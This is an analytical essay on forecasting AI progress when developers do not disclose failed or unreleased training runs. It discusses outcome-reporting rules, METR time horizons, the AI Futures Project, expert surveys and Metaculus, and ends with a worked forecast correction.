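On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed instead that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and agree not to pass certain limits until they can monitor AI behaviour better. OpenAI published some of its internal measurements as a first step. On a sample of the company's own code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4's uncertainty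 at each step was equivalent to choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the newer model's to choosing among about 2.1.

Pachocki acknowledged that the disclosure would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. His proposal is far from a workable rule. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that it doesn't specify the milestone for lifting a limit or who would verify that developers had reached it. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) adds that developers use different data and that post-training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after pretraining.

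A capability limit also does little to expose failures, because a run that falls short never reaches it. But if every developer recorded the perplexity it expected before each run and the perplexity it measured afterward, as Marin does with its loss, an auditor could see which runs missed their targets.

### Why starts are not enough

Suppose an agency receives notices of ten large training runs and later sees six released models. The other four runs may have failed, or they may have produced excellent models that the developer uses internally, so the success rate could be anywhere from 60 to 100%. A forecaster who wants to know what a unit of compute produces needs the results of those four runs to narrow that range.

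For safety reasons, too, the agency needs reports of how training runs turned out. An unreleased model that works may be dangerous, while an abandoned one probably isn't, and officials can't tell from a notice sent before training which of the two they are dealing with. Legislators are much more likely to require reports for safety than to improve forecasts.

Drug regulation is a partial precedent. Companies had to register their trials and submit the results to the FDA, so Turner and colleagues could compare the complete record with the published one. With only a list of trials, they could have counted those missing from the journals but not determined whether the missing results were unfavourable.

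An outcome report could be short. When a run ended, the developer would state how much compute it had planned and used, whether it had completed the run or stopped it early, how the result compared with its forecast, and whether it planned to release the model. It would update the report if those plans changed, for example if it shelved a model it had intended to release. The agency could publish yearly totals without naming companies. With so few developers, rivals might still guess whose run had failed, so the agency might have to combine several years of data.

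### Secrets, leaks and paperwork

Companies would object that even a short report reveals trade secrets. A rival could use a model's design or the reason a method failed, but would gain much less from learning that one unnamed run had missed its target. Delaying publication also helps. More than 80% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old, so a report published after two years would mostly concern products that customers had stopped buying. Training methods can stay valuable for longer, which is a reason to leave them out of the report.

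Leaks are a more serious problem. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, though its proposal had companies send their notices by email. A file of every leading developer's plans for the next six months would attract foreign spies and dishonest investors. Alphabet lost about 4% of its value on the day Bloomberg described the trouble with Gemini 3.5 Pro, so someone who learned of such trouble early could make a lot of money. Results from completed runs would be less useful to a spy than plans, but news of a recent failure could be just as useful to an investor.

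The paperwork would be modest. BIS estimated that its quarterly reports would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if 15 companies had to file. Even at $200 an hour, the total would be $1 million, or 0.2% of the cost of one $500 million run. The estimate came from the agency that wanted the reports, and companies would also have to meet EU and state requirements. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, the burden would still be small for developers of this size.

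A high threshold would rightly exempt most failed runs from reporting. Only four of Kyutai's 1,472 failed runs used more than a year of a single chip's time. An agency that asked about all 1,472 would learn mostly about software bugs and very little about the direction of AI.

### Split runs and outdated thresholds

A company could avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a model's training into stages. Suppose it uses three stages of 4 × 10²⁵ operations each. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exceed the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order, which counted the computing used to train a model. But BIS proposed to count each training run separately, and no single stage reaches 10²⁶. BIS defined a training run broadly enough that it could have argued the three stages were one run, though the company could have disputed this. The EU and California avoid the problem by adding up the compute for each model.

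Even when compute is added up, a company could relabel a run by calling a failed attempt an experiment or saying the project continued under another name. Both descriptions can be true, as OpenAI's history with Orion suggests. An agency would need the plan from before the run to judge whether the company changed its description after seeing the result.

Efficiency gains can also bring training runs below the reporting thresholds. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. A model that would once have needed 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP might now need little more than 2 × 10²⁵, which is well below the American thresholds. Anthropic acknowledged in its June proposal that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggested that legislators might eventually add a threshold based on capabilities.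 Such a threshold would be worse for reporting failed runs, because it would not cover a model that failed to become capable.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of individual models. It argues that rules based on a model's characteristics may quickly become outdated and that regulators would struggle to keep updating them. An entity-based rule could require any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research to account for all its large runs, however efficient they were.

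Such a company could also report its total computing time each year, divided among released models, internal models, stopped runs and experiments. Splitting a run into smaller ones wouldn't reduce the total, and an auditor could compare it with the capacity of the company's clusters, which Biden's order had required their owners to report. The company would still decide what to call an experiment, so the auditor would also need a record of which models the company had intended to release.

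## Whether forecasters correct for what they do not see

Nobody outside the AI companies has a full record of large training runs, so forecasters rely on public models, published scores and leaks. They can state a correction for hidden runs or forecast something that hidden runs barely affect, such as the best public score on a given date. A method with no stated correction may therefore still be sound, and the forecaster may not have overlooked the problem.

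### Which models METR counts

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks that take people between a second and 30 hours. For each model they fitted the curve

success probability = σ(β × (log h − log t))

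where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and σ converts any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. They then plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

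Kwa and colleagues define a model's release date as the day its developer first announced it. An unannounced run has no point on the graph, though the time it took can still widen the gap between other points. They also report a check that uses estimated training dates instead, one of several changes of method that left the results largely the same.

A company can announce a model well before customers get it, as with Claude Mythos. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which has the current chart, says its measurements cover public models, but METR added Mythos before its general release. The page also warns against treating it as "a complete record of the most capable models". After a May 2026 update, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement.

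METR also leaves out some weaker models that anyone could test. When it enlarged its set of tasks, it remeasured only 14 of 33 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that some of the others were no longer available or needed different software, and that some had been too far behind the leaders at release to affect the trend. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes METR for adding only models it expects to advance the frontier. This is a reasonable way to track the best models, but someone who used the chart to judge a typical new model would overestimate that model.

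CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* points out that the chart excludes a company's best internal model. If the delay before release is constant, this affects METR's trend very little. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a model with a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would arrive about 4.8 years after OpenAI's o1. If every horizon were really half as long, the date would move back by 0.6 years, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would move back by another 4.8. A constant delay acts like the first of these errors. With horizons doubling every seven months, a four-month delay makes the public horizon too short by a factor of

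2^(4/7) ≈ 1.5

That is smaller than METR's usual measurement error, which is a factor of about two in each direction. One of the paper's main authors gives this figure in METR (2026), a list of the method's limitations. The list covers the choice of tasks, the skill of the people who timed them and the difference between benchmarks and real work, but not failed runs or unreleased models. METR's chart page doesn't state an adjustment for them either.

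METR's choice of tasks affects the trend. When it used a larger set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two calculations used slightly different models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that errors in the estimated task lengths may have made the leading models' horizons about 30% too long, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. An ordinary delay before a model's release is no bigger a problem than either of these.

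### Staff surveys in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research. The group forecasts when a leading company will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its August 2026 update, it extrapolated METR's time horizons, the leading company's revenue, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's engineers.

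In the group's simplest calculation, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The time remaining is then

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 ≈ 21 months

which gives a date of about May 2028.

This method uses some evidence about unreleased models, because employees can report how much an internal model helps them. In Anthropic's surveys, the estimated uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 4 with Mythos the following April. The uplift minus one rose twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. But Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since 24 February, and measuring to that date instead would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 months. A fair comparison would also need the date when staff first had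 Sonnet, because an equal delay for both models would leave the doubling time unchanged.

The AI Futures Project made the opposite adjustment, lengthening its estimate of the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was above Anthropic's usual trend. This partly corrects for selection, since a growth rate calculated from data that end with an exceptionally good model will probably be too high.

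The August update doesn't state an allowance for failed runs that companies kept quiet about, but it does include broader allowances for things the model leaves out. Eli Lifland moved his forecast later to account for unknown limitations and mistakes, and Brendan Halstead reduced the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. These allowances could cover an unreported rise in the failure rate.

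The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as technically possible. This leaves out voluntary delays, such as Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run, but not the time companies lose to technical failures. The group fits its model to the current growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 15 points a year. That growth already reflects ordinary failures, so the model accounts for them as long as they stay about as common as before. Hidden failures matter more when the group simulates a future with more or less computing power, because it then has to assume how many points a tenfold increase in computing power adds.

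So far, other choices have moved the group's forecasts a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group adopted METR's new measurements. According to METR's list of limitations, changing a single setting for how quickly the growth of time horizons accelerates can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

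### What counts in surveys and on Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Each panelist decides which models and rumours to consider, so any correction for unreported failures is left to that person's judgement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

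An unreleased model can affect some survey questions more than others. In the 2025 paper, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Less than a year later, an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. If OpenAI had kept the proof secret, anyone checking the forecast would have wrongly concluded that this had not happened yet.

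The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' forecasts of METR's time horizons and of the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Forecasting METR's results also requires predicting which models METR will be able to test. The panel judges by majority agreement whether artificial general intelligence exists, so it is unlikely to count a system that a company keeps completely secret.

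Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts on questions with written rules for deciding the answer. A question about whether a named model will be released by a certain date resolves as "no" whether the training failed, the company kept the model for itself or it decided to wait. A forecast of when the first general AI will be publicly announced includes any delay between building it and announcing it. Metaculus users choose their own evidence, and the combined forecast doesn't show how many of them allowed for undisclosed training runs.

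Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, asked people to predict benchmark scores for the end of that year. The survey counted the best reported score, which left out even some released models. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, notes that the final score on one research benchmark came from Gemini 3 Pro, and that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, but nobody had tested them.

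| Forecasting work | Models that count | Date used | Unreleased models | Allowance for unreported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | mostly leading models that it chose to test | first public announcement | left out until announced | none stated |
| AI Futures Project | METR's models, plus revenue and staff surveys | mainly release | partly included through staff surveys | none stated in the August update |
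| Forecasting Research Institute | depends on the question | depends on the question | can count if the result becomes public | left to each panelist |
| AI Digest | best reported score on each benchmark | end of 2025 | count only if someone reports a score | left to each respondent |
| Metaculus | depends on the question | depends on the question | depends on the question | left to each user |

### Why early forecasts get more attention

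People also select which forecasts to publish. AI Impacts' older analysis, *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, gives several reasons why the public hears more often from people who expect human-level AI soon. They are more worried and have more to say, and publishers prefer alarming books. People who are optimistic about a field are also more likely to join it, so experts as a group may be too optimistic. Some of these pressures favour any surprising view, including the view that human-level AI is extremely far away.

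Another reason is that people who collect predictions may record only one side of a disagreement. The entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no machine would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. One collection recorded Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's.

AI Impacts also imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it. Their median forecast is in the 2020s, while the median for all ten is 2050, so a reader who relied on the published dates would get an estimate about 25 years too early.

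AI Impacts estimates that the real effect is less than ten years, based on a rough comparison of public statements with surveys. Surveys should suffer less from this problem because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions. But the AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through social media and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This may not have mattered much for short-term forecasts, since Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between respondents who expected such machines by 2030 and those who expected them later.

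### How the forecasts turned out

The AI Digest's respondents came close on some questions and missed others badly. They could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
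| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

On average, about 77% of the ranges contained the result, so the respondents were only slightly overconfident. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication and may have used the older figure to calculate what share of the OSWorld ranges contained the result.

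The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rose too, though respondents had given that only a 30% chance. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the question could be settled.

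Some respondents tried to correct for silence. They expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because evidence that a model was good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Companies were more willing to report such scores than they expected, and Epoch AI suspects that this expectation is one reason the forecast was 20 points too low. The evidence comes from the few dozen people who explained their answers, some of whom had also failed to extrapolate the existing trend.

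The FrontierMath question had a different reporting problem, because a developer's favourable score can make later progress look slower than it was. After the survey opened, o3 raised the best known score to about 24% in OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%, and Epoch AI also measured the final result of 40.7%. The best score therefore rose by 22 points after o3 on Epoch AI's tests alone, but by less than 17 points when measured from OpenAI's figure.

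The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress had been about 70 to 90% as fast as it had predicted in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder that the scenario placed at the start of 2027 would arrive in the middle of that year. The group graded its own work and dropped some older predictions from the comparison, and the result depends on how it combines the measures. But it estimated AI's contribution to research separately for public and internal models, so it avoided grading a prediction about a company's private systems against the company's public ones.

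A much older forecast greatly underestimated the pace of progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when companies would have it, and put its arrival around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later comparison of her assumptions with Epoch AI data, which found that effective compute, a measure combining computing power with improvements in how well developers use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. The gap arose mostly because training methods improved much faster than she had assumed. She had based her estimate of these improvements mainly on one image recognition paper, and she said at the time that she had researched this part least.

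### Why these errors can't measure the effect of silence

Hidden failures can make forecasts too fast, and hidden successes can make them too slow. *AI 2027* was too fast and the expert panel too slow, but both used much the same public record in 2025, with the same runs missing from it. Their opposite errors must therefore come largely from how they interpreted the record.

Errors can also cancel out, so learning about failed runs can make a forecast worse. Suppose the best score will rise by 14 points in a year. A forecaster who has heard only of successful runs overestimates what computing power can achieve, which adds 4 points to her forecast. She also fails to foresee a new training method, which subtracts 6. She predicts 12 points and is wrong by only 2. If she learned about the failed runs, she would correct the first mistake, predict 8 and be wrong by 6.

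To isolate the effect of silence, organisers would need two similar groups of forecasters to answer the same questions on the same day. One group would see only the public record, while the other would also see a confidential log of every large training run and its result. The difference between the groups' median forecasts would show how much the missing information affected them. The organisers could calculate this difference before the outcomes were known, but they would need the outcomes to find out whether the log made the forecasts more accurate.

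A simpler test would be to put the public record into a model like the AI Futures Project's, then add the missing training runs and change nothing else. METR did something close to this when it added unreleased models to Anthropic's trend, but that measured only the effect of hidden successes. Nobody has published a similar test for failed runs.

### Corrections a forecaster can use now

A forecaster without such a log can still reduce the resulting error, first by plotting the best scores against date instead of against the number of models or the compute used in their final runs.

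It also helps to keep a list of the models that developers promise, with the date of each promise and its outcome. Each model is best added when it is announced, because promises can disappear, as Claude 3.5 Opus did from Anthropic's website. The list needs to include kept promises too, since a list of only the famous disappointments would make failure look far too common. Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did, and so did gpt-oss-120b, the downloadable model that OpenAI postponed indefinitely in July 2025. METR had a result for gpt-oss-120b by 6 August.

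A record of broken promises can help a forecaster estimate the chance that the next large run will fail, though a failed run isn't always the reason a promise is broken. She shouldn't subtract the expected loss from a trend based on dates, because its slope already reflects past failures. The estimate can show how far a given year might depart from the trend, but it should change the central forecast only if failures have become more or less common.

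A forecaster should make separate forecasts for the best public model and the best model in existence, which recently seems to have been one to four months ahead. She should also give a wider range when companies may be hiding both failures and successes, since the two don't reliably cancel out.

Suppose a forecaster in September 2026 wants to predict the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index a year later. GPT-6 Astra has just scored 167, 17 points more than GPT-5. Without any corrections, she expects one more improvement of the same size and predicts 184. If scores vary around her prediction with a standard deviation of 3 points, her 80% range is about 180 to 188.

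With the corrections, she starts from the recent trend of 14 points a year, which gives 181. She assumes that the leading developer's next large run has a 25% chance of failing, in which case smaller updates and rival companies would still add 8 points. To keep the average at 14, a year in which the run succeeds must add 16:

0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 8 = 14

The score would then be about 183 after a success and 175 after a failure. This uncertainty adds a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. She also allows for companies changing how long they keep their best models private. If that delay varies by about two months, it adds another 2.3 points:

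√(3² + 3.5² + 2.3²) ≈ 5.1

Her 80% range is now about 174 to 188. For the best model in existence, she assumes a lead of two and a half months and adds about 3 points, which gives 184.

| Forecast for September 2027 | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Best public score | 184 | 181 |
| 80% range | 180 to 188 | 174 to 188 |
| Best score, including private models | no separate forecast | about 184 |

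The failure rate, the 8 points and the standard deviations are assumptions, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. In this example, the corrections lower the central forecast by only 3 points and leave the top of the range unchanged. They mainly make a disappointing year much less surprising.

She can also estimate the effects of changes she cannot see. If the chance of failure rose from 25% to 50%, the expected gain would fall to 12 points and the best public score to 179. If companies instead kept their best models private for two months longer, the best public score would also be about 179. The best private model would score about 182 in the first case and 184 in the second, but neither the public score nor a missed release date would show her which case had occurred.
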